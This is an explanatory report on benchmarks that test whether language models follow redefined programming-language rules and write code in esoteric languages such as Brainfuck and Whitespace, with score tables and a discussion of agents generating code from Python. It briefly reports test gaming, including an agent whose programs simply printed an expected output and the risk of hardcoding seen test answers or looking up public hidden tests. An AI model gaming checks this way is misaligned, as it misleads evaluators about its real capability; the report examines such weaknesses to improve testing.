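The line above the bar is a condition, and the line below it describes one step in running the program. The letters v1, v2 and v3 stand for numbers, σ for the current values of the variables, and χ for the loops the program is currently inside. Under this rule, when the program reaches a sum of two numbers, it replaces the sum with the total, so 2 + 5 becomes 7. Other rules cover the earlier steps, such as looking up the value of a variable.

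In the swapped version, the condition becomes v3 = v1 − v2, and 2 + 5 gives −3. The other swapped pairs are * and /, < and >, <= and >=, == and !=, and "and" and "or". Words such as `while` and `break` keep their meanings. The version with invented symbols replaces all operators and keywords with characters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, but keeps their meanings.

There are three tasks. In the first, the model reads a program and gives the final value of every variable. In the second, it lists in order the rules that a single statement uses. For example, if n is 100, the statement `while (n <= 0) { halt; }` uses small-step rules 67, 68, 32, 1, 35 and 69. In the third, it writes out the whole run, giving the rule and the values of all variables at every step.

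The programs come in three sets.

| Set | Programs | Median length | Median steps in a run | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 lines | 20 | C++ solutions to coding problems, adapted by hand |
| Model-translated | 165 | 106 lines | 180 | C++ contest solutions, translated by a language model |
| Machine-generated | 165 | 794 lines | 190 | Random but valid code from a generator |

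Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models. Seven are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four normally answer straight away, so the researchers tested them with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

The prompt tells the model to use only the given rules and to assume they are correct. It also includes one worked example, a program that adds 10 and 23 to get 33. The template has a placeholder for the addition symbol, so the swapped version should show `a - b` giving 33, which would reveal one of the swaps.

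### Scores under ordinary and altered rules

The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which a model got every final value right. "No rules" means the prompt contained the program without the specification.

| Model | No rules | K: standard | K: swapped | K: invented | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 26 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
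| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

With standard rules, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 99 or 100%, so a test using only those rules would not separate them. Under the swapped K rules, o3-mini falls to 41% and Gemini only to 97%.

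Thimmaiah and colleagues define two measures for such comparisons:

- **Semantic conditioning** is the score with standard rules minus the score with no rules. It estimates how much the written rules help.
- **Semantic shift sensitivity** is the score with altered rules minus the score with standard rules. A large negative number means that the change hurt the model.

For o3-mini with the K rules, the first measure is 100 − 94 = +6 points. The second is 41 − 100 = −59 points for swapped symbols and 84 − 100 = −16 points for invented ones.

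Each measure can mislead on its own. GPT-5-mini scored 100% without any rules, so its conditioning score can't be positive, however closely it follows them. The standard rules of C* are also a poor test of whether a model uses the rules it is given, because they mostly repeat what it has already learned about C. Shift sensitivity can understate a weak model's reliance on habit, because a score that is already low can't fall far. GPT-4o-mini fell by only 20 points, to 6%, under the swapped K rules when it answered directly, while o3-mini fell much further.

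A model's score under swapped rules depends partly on the notation used to write them. QwQ 32B got 71% of the swapped programs right with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules, although both describe the same behaviour. With standard rules, it scored 98% in either notation. The o3-mini model did better with the small-step version. Chance variation is too small to explain these gaps, since the standard deviation across three runs of each reasoning model was never above 5.2 points.

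### Why swapped symbols hurt more

For most models, swapped symbols were much harder than invented ones, probably because a familiar symbol such as + already has a meaning that is wrong under the new rules. The model has to apply the new rule every time the symbol appears, and if it reverts to the usual meaning once, the calculation continues without any sign of a mistake. An invented symbol has no usual meaning to revert to, which probably makes the model more likely to refer to the written definition.

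The effect of step-by-step reasoning fits this explanation. With the K rules, reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 26% to 78% under standard rules and from 8% to 38% with invented symbols, but lowered it from 6% to 2% under swapped rules. The three other models that normally answer directly showed a similar pattern. Reasoning helped the models carry out a long calculation, but they apparently still used the symbols' usual meanings.

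But the scores don't prove that habit caused the wrong answers, because a model might also have confused two of the new rules or lost track of a loop. A more direct test would count the wrong answers that match what the program computes under the ordinary rules, like the 10 in the toy example.

The low scores with invented symbols do not seem to be mainly due to the extra tokens that rare characters take up. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini with single-token symbols, its scores fell slightly, for example from 8.4% to 7.0% with the small-step rules. They ran this check on only one model, and its scores were already low.

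### What models knew about single rules

A model that cannot read formal notation would fail all these tasks regardless of its habits. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore used a multiple-choice test to check whether the models could read the rules. In half the questions, the model read a description in English and chose the matching rule from five, and in the other half it read a rule and chose the matching description. Where possible, the wrong options came from closely related rules, such as the rule for evaluating the right-hand side of a sum instead of the rule for adding the two numbers.

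Most models got nearly everything right, including with swapped and invented symbols. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which chose the correct small-step rule about 80 to 90% of the time. When they were wrong, they usually chose a neighbouring rule. When given the description of one rule for remainders, Qwen chose the next rule in the list every time.

This makes it unlikely that the stronger models failed because they could not read the notation. But recognising a rule among five options is easier than finding it among 78 and applying it. The test didn't require models to work out 2 + 5 under the swapped rules, so a model could match the description to the rule and still answer 7 if given that sum.

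The second main task, listing the rules for one statement, comes closer to testing whether a model can apply a rule. Under the swapped K rules, o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%, while Gemini went from 99% to 98%. Most models' scores fell less on this task than on predicting final values. One reason may be that a model can find the rule for + by looking for the symbol +, regardless of what the rule does with the numbers. It needs to know a symbol's new meaning mainly when a comparison decides what happens next.

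### The paper's title and its best model

An early version of the paper had the subtitle *Large Language Models as Programming Language Interpreters*, and the conference version is called *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. The new title fits most of the eleven models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs. Gemini solved 97 or 98% of the human-written programs with swapped symbols, which it could not have done by leaning on its priors.

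Longer programs were harder for Gemini. These are its scores with the K rules.

| Program set | No rules | Standard | Swapped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Model-translated | 91% | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Machine-generated | 73% | 69% | 26% | 49% |

On the machine-generated programs, swapping the symbols lowered Gemini's score from 69% to 26%. Some of this drop probably wasn't due to habit, because invented symbols also lowered the score, by 20 points. If unfamiliar rules account for roughly 20 points in such programs, the conflict with habit accounts for the other 23. With the small-step rules, swapped symbols lowered the score by 30 points and invented ones by 22, which leaves only 8 for the conflict. This rough estimate suggests that part of Gemini's difficulty was using any unfamiliar rules in a long program.

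Swapping lowered Gemini's score by 43 points on the machine-generated programs but only 9 on the translated ones. The number of steps doesn't explain the gap, since programs in both sets take about as many steps to run. The generated code is far longer, though, and each line can require many lookups. The first `if` condition in a published example contains eight operators with swapped meanings, and applying the usual meaning to any one of them can lead to the wrong branch. Gemini still got 53% of individual variables right on the swapped programs, about twice its score for whole programs.

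The third task gives another reason to separate habit from general difficulty. Only four models produced a fully correct record of a run, even on the human-written programs. Gemini did best, scoring 25% under the K rules whether the symbols were standard, swapped or invented. Under the small-step rules, it scored 32% on the standard version and 35% on both altered ones. Changing the rules did not lower its scores, so its many failures must have come from something else, such as how long and exact the answer had to be.

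Even the standard rules sometimes lowered scores. On the machine-generated programs, Gemini scored 73% without them and 69% with them. GPT-5-mini fell from 57% to 51% with the K rules. Here the model may do better by treating the program as ordinary C than by working through a long set of formal rules. This is possible only because the standard rules agree with C.

### Predicting whether a program runs

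These tasks require long, exact answers, so a model might understand the altered rules and still fail. In their follow-up, Marinov and colleagues asked models only whether a C* program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks.

The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. This gave 2,946 programs, a sixth of them valid. They tested only open models. The table shows results for the three best on human-written programs.

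| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: invented | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 79% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99% | 81% | 72% | 97% | 78% | 68% |

Across all the models, swapped symbols lowered the score by a median of 19 points and invented ones by 32. PLSemanticsBench found the opposite order, but the two results are compatible because the swap directly conflicts with habit in only one of the five faults, division by zero. The swap leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder symbol unchanged, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever the operators mean. Marinov and colleagues also swap the symbols in the programs, so `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless under the usual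 rules.

A model that ignored the swap but made no other mistakes would therefore still get about five-sixths of the answers right, or 83%. Swapped comparisons could change this a little by affecting which lines run. The three best models scored 71 to 81%, so their results look much like those of such a model. The researchers also found that models became worse at spotting division by zero under the swap. This is the one fault that tests the conflict, and the models may have done much worse on it than the moderate drop in the overall score suggests.

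Invented symbols affect more of the task because they replace `break` and `continue`, so the model has to learn the new symbols before it can notice one in the wrong place. Models had particular difficulty identifying these misplaced statements when they were written with invented symbols. With the K rules, however, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's score hardly dropped, and it got 98%.

In some failures, the model only cited the wrong rule. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly detected a remainder operation with a zero divisor but gave rule 24 instead of rule 23. On human-written programs, the models more often erred by accepting a faulty program as valid. On the machine-generated set, the models did worse even with standard rules. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% with the K rules, 58% with swapped symbols and 68% with invented ones.

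### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these two experiments are now old. Researchers have tried the same method on some newer models, but with logic problems instead of programs.

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 short questions, seven of which redefined a familiar symbol or term. Claude and ChatGPT each got six of the seven right, and Gemini got five. One question redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked the models to simplify "AB or A′B", where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition the expression is always true, but ChatGPT and Gemini used the ordinary meaning and answered B.

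Claude followed the definition there but rejected another, which described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is how an AND gate behaves. Claude treated the description as a mistake and used the standard NAND behaviour. A model may therefore depart from a written rule because it thinks the author got it wrong. This explanation is less likely for PLSemanticsBench, which instructs models to assume that the rules are correct. With only seven questions, the scores are weak evidence of how often newer models ignore definitions.

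*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) reports a larger test. It uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which describes a set of "worlds" and specifies which of them can be reached from which. The worlds are like rooms connected by doors. Suppose an alarm is sounding in the room you are in. Does every room you can enter next have a door to a room where an alarm is sounding? If all doors work in both directions, the answer is yes, because each of those rooms has a door back to yours. If some doors are one-way, the answer may be no.

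Each of the 160 main problems appears twice, with the same statements but different rules that make the correct answers opposite. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. If it ignores the rules and gives the same answer twice, it scores 0%, while random answers would score 25% on average. It could reach 50% by learning which answer usually goes with each rule, without reading the rest of the problem.

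| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct answer | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct answer | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct answer | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct answer | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct answer | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 88.1% |

With the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% when it could reason first (last row). Low scores from direct answers are therefore poor evidence that a model can't follow unusual rules. Claude Sonnet 5's score also understates its ability, because more than a quarter of its pairs contained an answer in the wrong format. It got 89.7% of the remaining pairs right.

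As with QwQ, the wording of the rules made a large difference. On a separate set of 50 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the conditions in English, 6% when it spelled out their definitions, and 44% when it used a formal notation. No format was best for every model.

Andrieu and Sileo also looked for the models' habits by leaving out the rules about which worlds can be reached and comparing each model's answers with six standard systems of modal logic. The models often answered as if a particular system applied. But a model's default system did not reliably predict which mistakes it made when the prompt stated the rules, so a model that ignores a written rule isn't always falling back on a familiar one.

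## What changes when the model can run its programs

A programmer learning a new language usually writes something, runs it and fixes what went wrong. Many custom-language tests don't let the model run its programs. In Cangjie, the agent solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks when it couldn't run code.

In EsoLang-Bench the difference was much larger. In March 2026 Sharma and Chopra reported that the highest score in any of its five languages was 13.8%. By June, an agent with unlimited test runs had solved 319 of 320 problems in four of those languages.

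### EsoLang-Bench with limited feedback

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. A model has to solve each one in five languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda. The May 2026 revision lists five models: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each prompt contained the language's documentation, the problem and an instruction to return only the program.

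The researchers compared five ways of prompting. The first gave the model only the documentation and the problem, and the second added three solved examples. In the third, the model saw the results of running its program and could revise it up to five times. The fourth and fifth also used these results, but the fourth added written advice from a second call to the model, and the fifth had the model plan an algorithm in pseudocode before writing code. Neither improved on the third.

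The table shows the strongest model's scores with three of these methods.

| Language | Documentation only | Three solved examples | Interpreter feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The March version lists these scores under GPT-5.2. The May revision names GPT-5.4 instead, but the best scores, the average gain from examples and the statistical results are unchanged, so the figures may still describe the older model.

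The average gain from the solved examples was only 0.8 points, which is less than one problem in 80 and could easily be chance. It should have been larger, because the three tasks in the Brainfuck examples (printing "Hello World!", echoing a line and adding two integers) are also among the 80 problems. Unless the researchers left those problems out of the score, a model could have gained up to 3.75 points by copying answers from its prompt.

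The task of adding two integers shows how the feedback worked. Given the input "5 7", a Brainfuck program that can only handle single digits calculates 12, adds 48 to turn it into a character, and prints `<`, the character with code 60. For each of the six tests, the model then saw the input, the expected output (here "12"), the actual output and any error message. The same six tests decided the score, so the model had seen every expected output and could in principle write a program that only recognised those six inputs.

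Feedback from running programs helped mainly in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where a wrong output such as `<` gives some information about the mistake. In Whitespace and Unlambda, most programs failed before they ran, so the feedback showed only that the syntax was wrong.

The paper also tests two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (13.8%), and Claude Code solved ten. Each solved seven in Befunge-98. In Brainfuck, both agents could do tasks such as reversing a line of text but usually failed when they had to read or print whole numbers. Codex made ten attempts at adding two integers, and some of its later programs just printed "12".

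No model or agent solved a problem above the easiest level, which Sharma and Chopra took as evidence of "a hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities".

### The same problems with unlimited test runs

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six newer or differently equipped agents on the problems, but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

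Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one long session per language. It had a page of documentation, a folder for its files and a shell, which is a text window for running commands. It could run programs on its own inputs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. A submission had to pass all six hidden tests, and the agent never saw their inputs or expected outputs. Files stayed in the folder from one problem to the next, so the agent could reuse earlier work.

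| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers repeated every session twice, and no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they also ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a third program, OpenCode, instead of their own companies' agent software. Each model solved only one or two fewer problems per language, so the companies' software doesn't explain the high scores.

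All six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages across these four languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar languages expose differences that ordinary coding tests miss. But GPT-5.4 ran with very high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 mini with medium effort, so model size alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The agent listed as Kimi K2.5 ran under the identifier `kimi-k2-thinking`, which looks like the name of a different Kimi model. GPT-5.4 also scores 319 out of 320, so the benchmark can't distinguish between models that are better than GPT-5.4.

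The hidden tests come from a public dataset, so an agent could have cheated by looking them up. The rules forbade this, and the published excerpts show agents building their solutions step by step.

### Writing programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents generated most of their Brainfuck with Python programs, a technique called metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this. The short Python program below, written for this report as an illustration, generates Brainfuck that adds 5 and 3.

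```python
cells = {"a": 0, "b": 1}
position = 0
code = ""

def go_to(name):
    global position, code
    steps = cells[name] - position
    code += ">" * steps + "<" * -steps
    position = cells[name]

def add(name, number):
    global code
    go_to(name)
    code += "+" * number

def move(source, target):
    global code
    go_to(source)
    code += "[-"
    go_to(target)
    code += "+"
    go_to(source)
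    code += "]"

add("a", 5)
add("b", 3)
move("b", "a")
print(code)
```

The output, `+++++>+++[-<+>]`, is a Brainfuck program that puts 5 in the first memory cell and 3 in the second. The loop in square brackets then subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0, which leaves 8 in the first.

The Python program is longer than the Brainfuck, but it saves more work as the task grows. The function `go_to` keeps track of the current position on the tape, so the programmer can refer to cells by name instead of counting arrows. If `b` has to move one cell to the right, changing `"b": 1` to `"b": 2` produces `+++++>>+++[-<<+>>]`. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand would have to find and correct every affected arrow. Once `move` works, every later program can reuse it.

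Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, the longest of them 115 characters. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it wrote a generator, a program that outputs Brainfuck code. In one recorded session, the first generator's code stored each number in a single cell and passed two of the six tests. A cell holds only values from 0 to 255, so that method works for 5 + 7 and 0 + 0 but fails for negative numbers and for 999 + 1. Opus then rewrote the generator to give every decimal digit its own cell, plus one for the sign. The new Brainfuck program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests.

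The agent kept the Python functions and built on them. When it later had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, it planned to combine its existing code for multiplication and the greatest common divisor. Reuse also made later problems take fewer output tokens. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the output tokens Sonnet 4.6 used.

In Whitespace, Opus started generating code even earlier. Before the first problem, it wrote an 84-line program that turned instructions such as `push`, `dup` and `add` into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. With this program, writing Whitespace was much like writing the toy stack language from the first section. Whitespace also has instructions for reading and printing whole numbers, which Brainfuck lacks. Sharma and colleagues write that Whitespace programs are often short enough to write directly, but elsewhere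 they say that a generator is necessary because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt invisible characters. This helps explain the zero scores in Whitespace under the earlier set-up, where the models had to produce the invisible characters themselves instead of using a script as the agents could.

### Forbidding generators

An agent that writes generators may simply be a better agent that would have succeeded without them. To test this, the researchers made Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly, without generators. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98.

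The generator didn't have to be in Python. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

The ban probably overstates the effect of generators, because the researchers enforced it partly by taking away the shell. Agents also use the shell for other work, such as writing scripts that try hundreds of inputs or display the tape after every step. The test's own command for running a Brainfuck program normally goes through the shell too. Sharma and colleagues say that they kept everything else the same, but they don't explain how the agents ran their programs without it. A cleaner experiment would leave the shell in place and reject only generated submissions.

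Scores under the ban are still much higher than those from the first set-up. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the language directly, while the strongest model with limited feedback had solved five. Only 20 of the 80 problems are in the easiest group, so at least nine of the 29 were harder, and by the same reasoning Opus solved at least seven harder problems. Even agents that write Brainfuck themselves are therefore not generally limited to the easiest problems.

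Generators seem to matter most for the hardest problems. In another run, Opus could test its programs up to 30 times per problem. It solved 13 of the 20 hardest Brainfuck problems, using generators for all 13.

### Advice and helper code

The weaker agents could also have used generators, but they usually didn't, or couldn't get them to work. To find out whether they lacked the idea or the skill, the researchers gave three of them two kinds of help.

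The first form was written advice for the agent, based on Opus's successful sessions, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, build reusable functions, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. The second form added working code to this advice. For Brainfuck, the code tracked cells, did decimal arithmetic and printed numbers, but it contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

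| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference. Agents often followed it and wrote a generator, but either the generator produced faulty Brainfuck or they went back to editing the output by hand. With working code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middling agents understood the strategy but couldn't build the tools it required.

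This is convincing for Brainfuck. But the helper code also handled whole numbers, the part of Brainfuck that the earlier agents had failed at. An agent that calls a ready-made function to print a decimal number doesn't need to know how to do it in Brainfuck. Sonnet's 64 therefore mainly shows that it can write Python with a small, unfamiliar library, which Haiku 4.5 could barely do.

The Befunge-98 result needs another explanation, because the helper code for that language contained no generator, only a simulator. The simulator was a Python program that runs Befunge-98 code, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 solved problems to 64. The agents may have read the simulator's source code as documentation, since it defines exactly what each instruction does, including the order in which subtraction takes its two numbers. They could also have edited it to print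 the stack after every step. Giving one group the simulator without its source, and another the source without permission to run it, would show whether reading the code or running it mattered.

### Avoiding the language or adapting to it

It is debatable whether a program generated from Python should count in a test of Brainfuck.

One view is that the agent has avoided the unfamiliar language. It needs to know Brainfuck well enough to write a few dozen small functions, and after that it is mostly programming in Python. A tester trying to learn whether the model could keep track of a Brainfuck program would learn little from GPT-5.4's 79 solved problems. The model may also have seen this strategy in training, since programmers have long written Brainfuck generators. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check what the strongest models saw in training.

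They argue instead that finding such a route is the ability worth measuring. Human programmers do the same, since almost nobody writes machine code by hand when a compiler can produce it. An agent also has to understand the language to build a generator. If `move` produced `[-<+]` instead of `[-<+>]`, the loop would end each pass on the wrong cell, and every program that used it would be wrong. The agent has to learn the rules, put them into code, and test that code until it works. The experiment with written advice shows that this is difficult even for agents that have been told what to do.

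The Shakespeare results also suggest that agents can succeed without avoiding the language. The strong agents mostly wrote their Shakespeare programs directly, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems, whereas the best score in the first set-up was two.

Which score is more useful depends on what the tester wants to know. A company with an in-house language may be happy with generated configuration files that nobody has to read. But if its programmers have to maintain the code, a 24,500-character program for adding two numbers is useless, however many tests it passes. In that case the direct-writing score is closer to what the company needs, though neither score measures whether people can read the code. Reporting both scores is better than choosing one, as long as the agent keeps its other tools when it writes directly.

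### What held the first scores down

The two set-ups differ in so many ways that the jump from 11.2% to nearly 100% can't be credited to running programs alone. Several limits in the first set-up could have lowered its scores.

The models were told to return only the program, without comments. This ruled out using a Python script to generate the program, because a script was not an acceptable answer and the model had nowhere to run one. Brainfuck ignores ordinary letters, so if comments had been allowed, a model could have written a cell's name beside each step to keep track of its position. The instruction probably did less harm to the reasoning itself, since models such as GPT-5.4 can reason before they answer.

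The output limit of 32,000 tokens matters for long programs. A Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters might fit, because one token can cover several repeated symbols, but the model's reasoning often counts towards such a limit too. The model would also have to write every symbol correctly. The agents had the same limit for each turn, but it hardly affected them in Brainfuck, because they only had to write a short Python file and the computer produced the rest. Counting the answers that reached the limit would show how much it mattered in the first set-up.

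The models also started from nothing on every problem, whereas an agent that worked out how to print a decimal number on the fourth problem could reuse that code on the next 76. The agent's 80 results are not independent, because one good helper file early in the session can improve the results on dozens of later problems. This makes its score harder to compare with the score of a model that starts from nothing each time.

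More test runs helped only some agents. The researchers limited runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem. As the limit rose, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both. With a limit of 30, Opus solved many of its Brainfuck problems within three runs. The five revisions in the first set-up might therefore have been enough for many problems if the model had also had a generator.

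The interpreters also had different limits. The first set-up stopped a Befunge-98 program after 200,000 steps, while the agent test allowed ten million. A correct but slow program could fail under the lower limit, although many of the failed Befunge-98 programs were stuck in endless loops and would have failed under either limit.

On Brainfuck, the score rose from five problems with limited feedback to 29 when GPT-5.4 wrote programs directly as an agent, and to 79 with generators. About a third of the improvement came before generators, from some mixture of more test runs, more submissions, saved files and possibly a newer model. The remaining two-thirds came from allowing generators and restoring shell access. To separate these causes, a tester would have to add them one at a time to the original set-up and use the same model throughout.

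### EsoBench: learning the rules from the interpreter

The model had documentation in all these experiments, so it used the interpreter mainly to find mistakes. EsoBench, by CaseysEvals, provides no documentation, so the model has to work out the rules of a private language by running programs in it.

The model gets a list of the language's symbols, one example program with its output, and a problem. In the published sample, the example prints the powers of two, and the model has to print the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and so on). It can send up to 50 messages, each with one program of at most 20 lines, and it sees what each program prints. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, and the interpreter cuts off output after 100 characters.

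Success depends on choosing informative experiments. In the toy stack language, for example, running `MUL` on 3 and 4 would show whether it adds or multiplies, but running it on 2 and 2 would not. A model that keeps submitting full solutions may use up its 50 messages without learning which instruction it has misunderstood.

There are six tasks with five versions each, 30 problems in all. The first task needs no knowledge of the language, because the model can solve it by adapting the example. The last requires features that the example doesn't show. The model could work out the answer itself and write a program that just prints it, so CaseysEvals inspects every apparent solution to make sure the program does the calculation.

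A correct solution in the first message scores 100 points, and each further message lowers the score by 2. A model that succeeds on message k gets 102 − 2k points, or 2 points on message 50, and an unsolved problem scores 0. The final score is the average over the 30 problems. A final score of 100 is practically impossible because the harder problems require some experiments first.

CaseysEvals reports that nine of the first 16 models solved five of the 30 problems (16.67%). Each task has five versions, so these models probably solved only the first task, which needs no knowledge of the language. Their scores ranged from 12.5 to 16.7 points. A model scores 16.7 if it solves all five problems in the first message, and 12.5 if it needs 13 or 14 messages on average.

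These results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. The model was also tested in a chat where its only tool was the private language's interpreter. An agent with a shell could save its findings in a file, build its own simulator of the language, and compare its predictions with the real output.

The points combine how many problems a model solves with how quickly it solves them. A model that solves half the problems in the first message and fails the rest scores 50, and so does one that solves every problem in message 26. The second model has learned more of the language, so the share of problems solved measures learning better than the points do.

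## Scoring the programs and allowing for chance

The main result of most custom-language tests is the percentage of problems solved, which depends on how strictly the tester grades each program and how many attempts the model gets. On a small test, chance can also explain much of the gap between two scores.

### From valid syntax to correct output

A grader normally checks, in order, whether the program parses (obeys the syntax), runs without an error, and gives the right output on every hidden test case. Suppose the task in the toy stack language is to print n⁴, and four models submit these programs.

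| Program | Parses | Runs | Output for n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DUP`, `MUL 2`, `PRINT` | No | | |
| `MUL`, `DUP`, `MUL`, `PRINT` | Yes | No | |
| `DUP`, `DUP`, `MUL`, `MUL`, `PRINT` | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| `DUP`, `MUL`, `DUP`, `MUL`, `PRINT` | Yes | Yes | 16 |

The third program computes n³, so it passes the first two checks and fails the last. But n³ and n⁴ are equal when n is 0 or 1, so a tester who used only those inputs would accept it. Toy programs cannot loop or branch, so every number they print is a polynomial in n. Two different polynomials of degree four or less agree on at most four inputs, so five inputs would expose any wrong formula of that kind. In a language with loops and conditions, a wrong program could pass all five.

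Weak tests are a known problem in ordinary coding benchmarks. In *OJBench* (2025), a set of programming-contest problems, every model's score fell as the researchers used more test cases. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that 19.78% of software repairs previously counted as correct were wrong. It also found that harder benchmarks do not necessarily have stronger tests.

One easy safeguard is to run a deliberately useless program through the tests. In the toy language, `PUSH 0`, `PRINT` would pass the n = 0 case of the n⁴ task. *ProgramBench* (2026) found that a useless program passed 18.5% of its tests on average. Some tests, for example, only required the program to finish without crashing. An automatic check for weak tests cut the figure to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests that the useless program still passed.

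### DSL-Bench: 18 languages and seven models

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs with valid syntax are also correct. It tested seven models on 18 working DSLs, including Verilog for hardware, Cypher for searching graph databases and Solidity for blockchain contracts. On average, 31.4% of programs passed the syntax check and 11.6% were correct, so more than 60% of those that passed the check failed the task.

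The checks differ between languages. The grader simulates Verilog circuits, compares the results of Cypher queries, and inspects the structure of programs in Nextflow, a language for biological data processing. Even the "syntax" check for Cypher involves running the query.

Scores varied widely by language. The models did best in GDScript, a language for video games, with 47.1% correct, and in Verilog, with 42.4%. All seven scored zero in three languages. In two of these, OpenQASM 3 (for quantum computers) and UFL (for equations in physics), almost every program failed the syntax check. In the third, Nextflow, programs often passed the check but then failed the task.

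Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the languages and how much from the models. Suppose, for example, that model A scores 40% in one language and 0% in another, while model B scores 50% and 10%. The overall average is 25%. The language averages (45% and 5%) are each 20 points from it, and the model averages (20% and 30%) are each 5 points from it. The method compares the squares of these distances, 400 and 25, so the languages account for 94% of the variation and the models for 6%.

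In DSL-Bench, differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness and differences between models for 8%. The other 15% came from models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages, and from chance. Average correctness ranged from 0% to 47% across languages, but only from about 5% (Qwen3-1.7B) to 18% (DeepSeek-V3.2) across models.

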